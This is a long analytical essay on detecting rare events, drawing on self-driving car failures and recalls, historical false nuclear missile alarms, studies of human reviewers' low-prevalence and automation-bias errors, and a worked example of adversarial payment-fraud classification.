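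| Frequency of each kind | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | no known surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second example, the developers have fixed about a thousand faults and made the car 1% safer. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the failure rate. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would cut the rate by less than 0.3%.

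Real failures have both common and rare causes, so fixing them brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls the level at which progress stalls a ceiling. One reason to expect many causes is that subsystems can interact. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem, which gives about 1.2 billion possible combinations.

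### The Good–Turing estimate

Both of Koopman's cars fail equally often, so the failure rate does not reveal which kind of car a developer has. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, can tell them apart:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of events

This is because the events whose kind occurs only once on the list are exactly those that would have surprised someone who knew only the rest of the list. Their share of the list therefore estimates how often the next event will be a surprise.

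With few causes, nearly every cause appears several times in 1,000 surprises, and the estimate is close to zero. The estimate rises to 99% when there are so many causes that about 990 of the 1,000 surprises each have a cause seen only once. If every fix works, the remaining failure rate is the old rate multiplied by this estimate, so a developer who has logged surprises by cause can predict roughly how much the fixes will help.

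### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that people use the term "long tail" too loosely, and that rarity makes learning hard whatever the shape of the distribution. If only the dangerous moments contain useful information, the uneventful ones have no average effect on the adjustments to a neural network's weights, but they add noise to each one. Liu and Feng prove that when a share p of the examples is dangerous, leaving out the uneventful ones reduces the variance of these adjustments by a factor of at least 1/p. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a network that trains on everything needs about a million times as many examples to reach the same precision as one that trains only on the dangerous moments.

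The proof assumes that uneventful examples contribute nothing to training on average. That assumption suits Feng's own work on training simulated drivers to behave dangerously, but it is less suitable for a missile classifier, because the classifier also has to learn what false tracks look like.

According to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle only ratios below a thousand to one. The imbalance in missile tracks, roughly 1,200 to one, is close to that limit. In driving, the imbalance also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

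Their argument explains why a network struggles to learn one rare situation. Koopman's argument is about how many such situations there are, so the shape of the distribution does matter to it. Developers can fix only one of his two cars, even though both have the same failure rate.

### Larger fleets and general-purpose models

A larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If those cars drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 4.4 billion miles a year. The fleet would encounter all of Koopman's 100 causes within months, but it would take 16 years to halve the failure rate of the car with 100,000 causes.

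General-purpose AI models offer another way to handle rare events, because a model that has learned about floods from text and video doesn't need examples of them in its driving data. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, presumably by relying on what they already know about the world. In 2024 they called language and vision models promising for this purpose but still prone to making things up. These models have improved greatly since.

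Koopman remains sceptical in a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He expects AI-generated training data to help with some unusual combinations but not with enough of them, and he thinks a tolerable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away". His claim that machine learning has no common sense is too strong for the best models of 2026, but a car's software has only a second or two to apply what it has learned, and it can detect a danger and still respond badly.

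Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that its remaining surprises seldom hurt anyone, but there may still be many of them. Reported incidents can also rise without the cars getting worse, since a fleet five times as large would have five times as many surprises at the same rate per mile.

### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 360 feet away, which left ample room to stop. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. After each switch it predicted her path without using her earlier movements,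 so it failed to detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from braking for false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The safety driver had been looking away from the road.

Koopman rightly argues in 2018 slides that this was not a freak event, because a pedestrian in the road is something to expect. Any list of hazards should have included the situation, but the software did not account for it.

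In an unusual crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, then stopped. According to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not keep track of where the woman was. The car then pulled over, its normal response to a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

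Cruise's list of scenarios included pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, but apparently not pulling over with a pedestrian under the car. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so road testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

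### School buses, floodwater and closed lanes

A school bus flashing its red lights is a foreseeable hazard, and American drivers must stop for it. Waymo's cars recognised the buses and stopped or slowed, but some then drove on while children could still be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to a rule against blocking buses and a software release of August 2025. The rule had caused no such trouble for a long time, but the release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

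Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix.

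That shows the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA could have collected incidents for up to a year afterwards. If it did so for the full year and the rate did not change, six in seven incidents would have come after the fix. "Most" could mean a much smaller share, which would imply that the rate fell. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

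One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November software correction could not have prevented the Waymo car's violation, because it resulted from the assistant's wrong answer.

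In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and classified it as possibly too deep to cross. The car slowed down but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy in which Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars operate, to make them less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. The remedy did not change how the driving software responds to one.

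Waymo has issued two recalls over cars entering closed freeway lanes. The June 2026 recall followed at least 13 cases of cars entering freeway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which injured anyone. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix.

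Apart from the Cruise crash, all of these situations were foreseeable, and in most of them the car had detected what mattered. This seems to count against the long-tail argument. Koopman would disagree, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a car's training data, which makes every mistake without an equipment defect an edge case. Under that definition, the claim that edge cases cause the failures can't be wrong, and it is little use in judging whether more data would help. He also observes, more usefully, that ordinary things can form a combination the car wasn't trained on, such as a stop sign on a pole that a road worker is holding, and that retraining on a known problem sometimes doesn't fix it.

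Recalls are also a biased sample of failures. Regulators usually act on patterns, so repeated failures lead to recalls, while a surprise that occurs once and hurts nobody may never become public.

### Five false missile alarms

Histories of missile warning have the opposite bias, because they concentrate on a few dramatic alarms. The table lists the five best known.

| Date | What the system received | What it reported | Evidence against an attack |
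|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | radar echoes from the rising Moon | a missile attack, 99.9% likely | no predicted impact points; the Soviet leader was in New York |
| 9 November 1979 | data from an exercise | a massive Soviet attack | satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | zeros that a faulty chip had changed to twos | varying numbers of missiles | displays disagreed; sensors had detected nothing |
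| 26 September 1983 | sunlight reflected from clouds | five American missiles | too few missiles; no confirmation from other sensors |
| 25 January 1995 | a real research rocket | a possible missile from a submarine | the rocket's course led away from Russia |

The 1960 alarm came from a new American radar in Greenland. The system had been operating for only four days, according to an account by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quoted in *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013). A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of these later pulses will place the Moon a few thousand miles away. The engineers had not allowed for this. At the command centre in Colorado, the displays that should have shown where and when the missiles would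 land stayed blank. Roy Slemon, the deputy commander, also reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while Nikita Khrushchev was at the United Nations.

A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the next two alarms. In 1979 a test scenario entered the live warning system, and for about six minutes the displays showed a realistic mass attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In 1980 the warning computers constantly sent messages to other command posts, with the missile count set to 000, to check that the lines worked. A 46-cent chip began changing some zeros to twos, so a display could show 2 or 220 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

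In both cases, officers contacted the sensor sites and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. Because the fault lay between the sensors and the displays, having a separate way to reach the people at the sensors helped, whereas extra satellites would not have.

The main source for the 1983 false alarm is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, who gave interviews about it years later. The satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle, partly to avoid reflected sunlight, but that night the Sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

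Some of his reasons were stronger than others. The warning system was new and he knew it had faults, which was good evidence that a false alarm was likely. His belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles was plausible, but there are no past attacks to confirm it, and a small strike against Soviet leaders might have looked the same. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, and it became strong evidence only as the minutes passed.

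In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a large rocket climbing off Norway, where American submarines might patrol. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. The radar operators were right about the launch, so this was purely a failure of attack detection.

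The Moon was the only hazard that the designers had clearly not anticipated. They knew that chips fail and that sunlight reflects from clouds, and Norway had announced its rocket launch. None of these warning systems used machine learning, but Horowitz and colleagues note that handwritten rules, which nuclear forces have used for decades, also perform poorly in novel situations.

### How many causes are still unseen?

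Each of the five causes occurs once in the table, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next serious false alarm will have a new cause is 5/5, or 100%. Five events are too few to support such a precise estimate, which also depends on how we count them. The Hart–Goldwater report describes two more cases. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included a real missile that at first seemed to threaten the United States.

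| Way of counting | Alarms | Causes seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five alarms in the first table | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Adding the repeat of 6 June 1980 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Adding the rocket body and the submarine exercise as well | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| The five alarms in three broad groups: reflections, false data, harmless rockets | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Engineers need finer categories than these broad groups, because a correction for moonrise does not prevent false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds. With finer categories, the estimated chance that the next alarm will have a new cause is well above half. But if there were only ten possible causes, all equally common, five alarms would have five different causes 30% of the time, and the chance of a new cause next time would be 50%. If the five known causes were the only ones, the probability of five alarms having five different causes would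 be below 4%.

The sample also overrepresents causes that occur once, because historians remember the strange alarms and operators deal with repeats of a known cause before they become famous. The alarms come from two countries and from equipment that no longer exists in that form. They suggest that further new causes are likely, but they aren't enough to support a percentage.

According to the Hart–Goldwater report, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor reports in the 18 months to June 1980, and 147 more to evaluate a possible threat. Sorting a complete log of those 147 by cause would have given a much more reliable estimate than five famous alarms.

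### Launch detection

Engineers who work on launch detection already have such a log. Suppose analysts find the cause of all 6,500 potential missile events in a month, and 13 causes occur only once. The estimated chance that the next event has a new cause is then 13/6,500, or 0.2%, so the next month should bring about 13 events with causes not seen this month. If the estimate rises, new satellites or a new war may have changed what the sensors detect, and engineers should test the software again.

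The software should abstain from classifying such tracks and pass them to a person. It could measure how far each new track lies from its nearest neighbours in the archive and abstain on the most distant 1%, or about two tracks a day. The distance has to combine all features, because a track's speed, altitude and position can each be ordinary but occur in a combination never seen before. Abstention can still fail. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident about exactly the cases it was not trained on.

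Another defence from automated vehicles is to pair the complicated software with a much simpler checker. In Koopman's slides, the checker is conventional software that is solely responsible for safety and can overrule the complicated software. A checker for missile warning could block any missile report without a track showing a physically possible flight path. This would probably have stopped the alarms of 1960 and 1980, but it would have let through the exercise data of 1979, which simulated a physically possible attack.

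A filter for false tracks also has something like a safe stop. If it starts to behave oddly, operators can switch it off and review every track themselves, as they did before. In peacetime that means reviewing more than 200 tracks a day instead of about 43. In a war there could be too many to review, so warning centres would have to practise with wartime volumes.

### Attack detection

A nuclear attack would be an unfamiliar input, so a detector that abstains whenever its data look unlike anything on record would probably abstain during a real attack, when its users most want an answer. Designers could add simulated attacks to the training data so that the detector treats a real attack as familiar, but it would then also treat exercise data fed in by mistake as familiar.

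Abstention still has some value here, because "cannot assess" is less misleading than an unsupported 99.9% probability, but it leaves people to solve the problem. Koopman lists the conditions for successfully helping an automated car. The car must request help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the situation and have the time and means to resolve it, and the answer must be correct. In Austin, the car requested help in time but received the wrong answer. An officer in a warning centre would have minutes to understand a situation that nobody has ever experienced.

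Logging every anomaly would reduce false attack alarms, and so would using sensors that fail in different ways, provided that the computers and communication lines behind them are also separate. Fixing failures as they occur does not work for missed attacks, because the first miss could be a catastrophe. Waymo took its cars off freeways until it had a solution, but no nuclear power will suspend missile warning when conditions are difficult.

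The safe stop is the hardest feature of automated driving to reproduce in missile warning. The NTSB notes that an automated car like Waymo's is supposed to handle its own failures by stopping safely, without a driver. A warning system has no output that is always safe, because a miss and a false alarm can both be catastrophic.

The nearest equivalent is a standing rule against launching weapons on an uncertain warning. A country can easily follow that rule only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Better software can't make the weapons survive, so governments have to build that ability into their forces.

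Designers also have to check that the fallback itself does no harm. Cruise's fallback was to pull over, which caused some of the injuries in San Francisco. If a "cannot assess" report automatically sent bombers into the air, an adversary might mistake the response to a failed sensor for the start of an attack.

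## Human operators who rarely see a real event

A person usually reviews an uncertain warning, either because the software abstains or because somebody has to confirm its alarm. How much safety this review adds depends on how well people perform when almost everything they check is harmless. Results from experiments in laboratories, hospitals and airports are fairly discouraging, but airports use a remedy that partly works.

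### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Psychologists call the base rate "prevalence" and this rise in misses the "low-prevalence effect".

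Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory.

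| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work. The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm in the laboratory harms nobody, so readers may flag cases more freely there. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and suggests that rarity may cause about half of the misses in breast screening.

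People who expect few targets demand stronger evidence before reporting one, so they in effect raise the alarm threshold. That alone does not seem to explain the radiologists' misses. If their suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for healthy breasts and for cancers, a threshold high enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 27% to 20% would have lowered recall from 88% to about 83%. Recall in normal work was 70%, which suggests that the radiologists also searched less thoroughly, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure. Attention probably matters too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

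The rarity of each kind of target also affects detection. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professional screeners, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. Still, the result suggests that an officer who often sees test launches from familiar ranges could miss a launch from an unfamiliar place.

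### Automation bias

Software could compensate for these lapses, but people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

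| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions rather than taking them from a working AI system. A hospital would be very unlikely to buy software that was wrong 30% of the time. But doctors would trust better software more, so they might question its rare mistakes even less.

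Experience protected readers more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). The software had wrongly marked harmless blood vessels as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the marks. Each group had only three readers, so the difference from the mammography result may be due to chance.

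Software can also mislead operators by failing to raise an alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median recall fell from 71% to 39% when the software failed to flag a cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

People and software can still do better together than people alone. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support raised the share of cancers detected without raising the false-alarm rate. A team's average performance can improve even when its members follow the software's mistakes, as long as those mistakes are few. That trade-off is worthwhile in a screening programme with thousands of cancers, but it is less reassuring in nuclear warning, where a single mistake could outweigh decades of correct results.

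People who show automation bias and people who ignore alarms are both relying on what has usually been true. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A nurse who gets seven or eight false sepsis alerts for every true one has good reason to doubt the next. Uber's test car in Tempe usually drove without needing help, and its safety driver was looking away from the road before the fatal crash.

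*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) points out that a missile warning system will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time, which convinces its operators that it is more accurate than it is. They would then be likely to trust it even if it missed a real attack. If most of its alarms had been false, they might also doubt a correct one.

### Skill after months with AI

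Software can also leave people less able to work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The doctors used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the video, and the doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

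| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software's marks and searched less carefully without them.

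The study compared different patients before and after the change and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had without it three months earlier. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably also changed. Loss of skill remains plausible, but this study can't show how much of the fall in detection it caused.

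A warning centre could test for it more reliably by randomly assigning some crews to practise regularly without the software, then having every crew assess the same archived tracks unaided.

### Artificial threats in real luggage

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not help, nor did splitting the picture in two. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. It disappeared when people had to pick the item most like a target in every picture, but returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target.

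Airports use a more successful method called threat image projection. The screening machine adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who notices a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the artificial image removed. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of these artificial threats. The idea is older than airport screening. The psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in connection with radar monitors in 1964.

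The method's clearest benefit is that it measures how well screeners detect threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for artificial threats, so the scores overstate how well they would detect a real threat.

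A score also needs many trials before it distinguishes good screeners from lucky ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. About 100 artificial threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for 0.8 or preferably 0.9. For 0.9, the formula gives k = 3.9, which means nearly 400 threats per screener. Telling screeners apart took even more threats when their scores were close to 100%.

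It is less certain whether artificial threats also improve detection. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures for two rare letters, T and O. The researchers added test pictures in which one letter appeared four times as often as the other. In the ordinary pictures, the share of letters found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently added letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though chance could explain the second increase. Practice therefore helps mainly with targets that resemble the artificial ones.

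Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports using the method detected more threats than airports that did not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a more direct test. Screeners found weapons more reliably in a set of bags that contained many, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where weapons were rare again. In hospitals the alternative is a second reader, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not raise recall above the level two readers achieved.

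The artificial images also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot these flaws instead of weapons.

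### Launch detection

The Space Force's filter for false tracks would raise the share of real missiles among displayed tracks from about 0.08% to 0.4%, which should make operators a little less likely to miss one. However, the remaining false tracks would be the ones that most resemble missiles, so each decision would be harder. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) similarly warns that if AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists who read a pile with more cancers may change their threshold without noticing.

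The filter would mark about 62,000 false tracks a year as doubtful, and might also mark at most about two real launches that way. If operators still see these tracks, as one public account describes, they would be looking for at most about one real launch in every 31,000 tracks. The low-prevalence effect would make them more likely to miss it, and so would automation bias, because the software would already have labeled the track doubtful. Showing the doubtful tracks is still better than hiding them, but developers shouldn't count on operators to catch many of the filter's mistakes.

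Artificial launches could give crews practice and show which launches they miss. Engineers could make them realistic by copying archived tracks into live data, and could include more of the launch types and locations that crews rarely see. The filter leaves only about 1,300 tracks a month, so at the airport rate of about 3%, a centre would add 39 artificial launches a month. If 20 operators shared them equally, each would need more than four years to see 100. Adding 260 a month would cut that to about eight months.

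But then about 98% of the missiles on the screen would be artificial, and an operator who spotted a real one would have good reason to assume it was a test. Airports accept this because the screener presses the same button either way and learns at once whether the threat was a test. A warning centre could do the same by requiring operators to report every apparent missile and having a separate computer stop reports of artificial ones before they leave the room. The computer must never stop a report of a real missile, so engineers would have to test it as thoroughly as the filter. Practising on a separate system avoids this danger, but crews would know that nothing they saw on it was real.

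### Attack detection

Armed forces have also long run exercises in which crews practise for a nuclear attack. Practice is useful for the steps that don't depend on what an attack looks like, such as phoning the sensor sites, which is how officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It is less useful for recognising an attack, because if practice mainly helps people detect targets like the ones they practised on, crews will mainly get better at detecting the attacks that exercise writers imagine. Warning centres also can't check their exercises against a real attack, the way airports can check their artificial threats against real smuggled weapons.

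Realism makes exercises more useful for training but also more dangerous, because operators would be more likely to believe an exercise that leaked into the live displays, as one did in 1979. Centres can reduce the risk by running exercises on separate computers, marking every exercise message as artificial, and having receiving systems reject marked messages outside an exercise.

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a real event for an exercise. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston phoned the military to report a hijacked airliner. According to the 9/11 Commission's report, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller settled the question in seconds. A crew looking at a radar track has no caller to ask, so it would need some other quick way to find out.

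Human review is supposed to protect against such errors, but a reviewer's confirmation is evidence of an attack only if the reviewer confirms true alarms more often than false ones. If a reviewer confirms a share a of true alarms and a share f of false ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by a/f. The mammography experiment suggests that this factor can be small. Inexperienced radiologists agreed with the software 79.7% of the time when it was right and gave a wrong rating 80.2% of the time when it was wrong. If all of those wrong ratings matched the software's, the factor is 79.7/80.2, or about 1, so their agreement adds no evidence. On the same assumption, the factor for very experienced radiologists is 82.3/54.5, or about 1.5.

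By comparison, the radiologists who read the inserted mammograms in normal work flagged 70% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases, a factor of 3.5. Suppose an attack alarm has a 9% chance of being real. If a reviewer who confirms real attacks 1.5 times as often as false alarms confirms this one, the chance rises to 13%. With a factor of 3.5, it rises to 26%. Reading mammograms is too different from reviewing attack alarms for these numbers to predict how officers would perform, but the comparison shows why a reviewer needs more than the software's conclusion.

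Falcone and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional warning operator in 2028 who can no longer check alarms against raw sensor data because modernised software has made the data inaccessible. Trained to report in less than two minutes, the operator can do little except pass on the software's answer. A better design would show the raw data first and record the operator's judgement before revealing the software's score. But this takes time, and an operator might be unable to interpret data from hundreds of satellites without software.

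Defenders of human review reply that people understand the political situation, which sensors don't measure. In 1960 an officer doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. That evidence doesn't depend on the radar working, so it can be given full weight. But political context can also make a false alarm more believable. When Stanislav Petrov judged one in September 1983, relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. An officer at a console may also know little more about the situation than what is in the news, which a general-purpose AI model can read too. Senior officials and leaders have better political information, so they are the most likely to add something useful, if the alarm leaves them time to think.

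The low-prevalence effect may be useful here. Evans and colleagues note that it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting something that almost never happens. An officer who demands unusually strong evidence of a nuclear attack is more likely to miss a real one, but less likely to help start a war by mistake. This trade-off suits a country whose forces could survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues propose that a president should be able to give a delayed order to retaliate and cancel it if the warning proves false. This would give the people reviewing an alarm more time.

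Any claim that a human check makes attack detection safer should be tested with human operators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Researchers could show such crews a mixture of false alarms and simulated attacks, with and without the software's score. If the false alarms came from recorded sensor data, researchers could directly measure how often crews reject the software's mistakes. For attacks, they could measure only how often crews recognise simulations.

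## Adversaries in payment fraud and in nuclear attack

Fraudsters study the detector and change their methods to get past it, and a government planning a nuclear attack would have good reason to do the same. Payment fraud is the only one of the four fields with long experience of such opponents. A tumour does not change shape because radiologists have learned to recognise it, and pilots and drivers normally want to avoid a collision.

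Updating a classifier as the data change does not solve this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for drifting data account for change over time, but not for change that the classifier itself provokes. The paper describes the problem as a game in which the classifier's makers and their opponent take turns.

### A bank and a fraudster take turns

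In their model, the opponent can alter positives to make them look like negatives, but each alteration has a cost. The opponent looks for the cheapest alterations that will get a case past the classifier, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. The classifier's makers can do the same calculation to predict which alterations the opponent will make, and flag cases that look like the result.

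Suppose fraudsters attempt 30 payments a day (all numbers here are invented). Each one the bank approves earns them $100, minus the cost of any disguise, and costs the bank $100. Each honest payment the bank blocks costs it $5.

| Way of paying | Cost of the disguise | Fraudster's profit if approved | Honest payments of this kind a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device, unfamiliar shop | $0 | $100 | 100 |
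| New device, familiar shop | $60 | $40 | 200 |
| Tricked customer pays from their own phone | $110 | −$10 | 5,000 |

At first the fraudsters use unfamiliar shops. The bank blocks all payments from new devices at these shops, which costs it $500 a day and saves $3,000. The fraudsters then switch to familiar shops, and the bank loses $3,500 a day, more than it would lose with no detector.

A bank that expects the switch can also block new devices at familiar shops. Frauds would make up 30 of 230 such payments, or 13%, well above the 4.8% threshold that these error costs imply. Blocking new devices at all shops costs the bank $1,500 a day, and the fraud stops because tricking a customer costs fraudsters more than it earns them. The bank then blocks 300 payments a day, all of them legitimate. If engineers retrained the classifier only on data from those days, it would stop blocking new devices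 and the fraudsters would come back.

A fraudster's disguise works best when it resembles something many honest customers do. If honest customers made 1,000 payments a day from new devices at familiar shops, only 2.9% of all payments of this kind would be fraudulent, and blocking them all would cost $5,000 to save $3,000.

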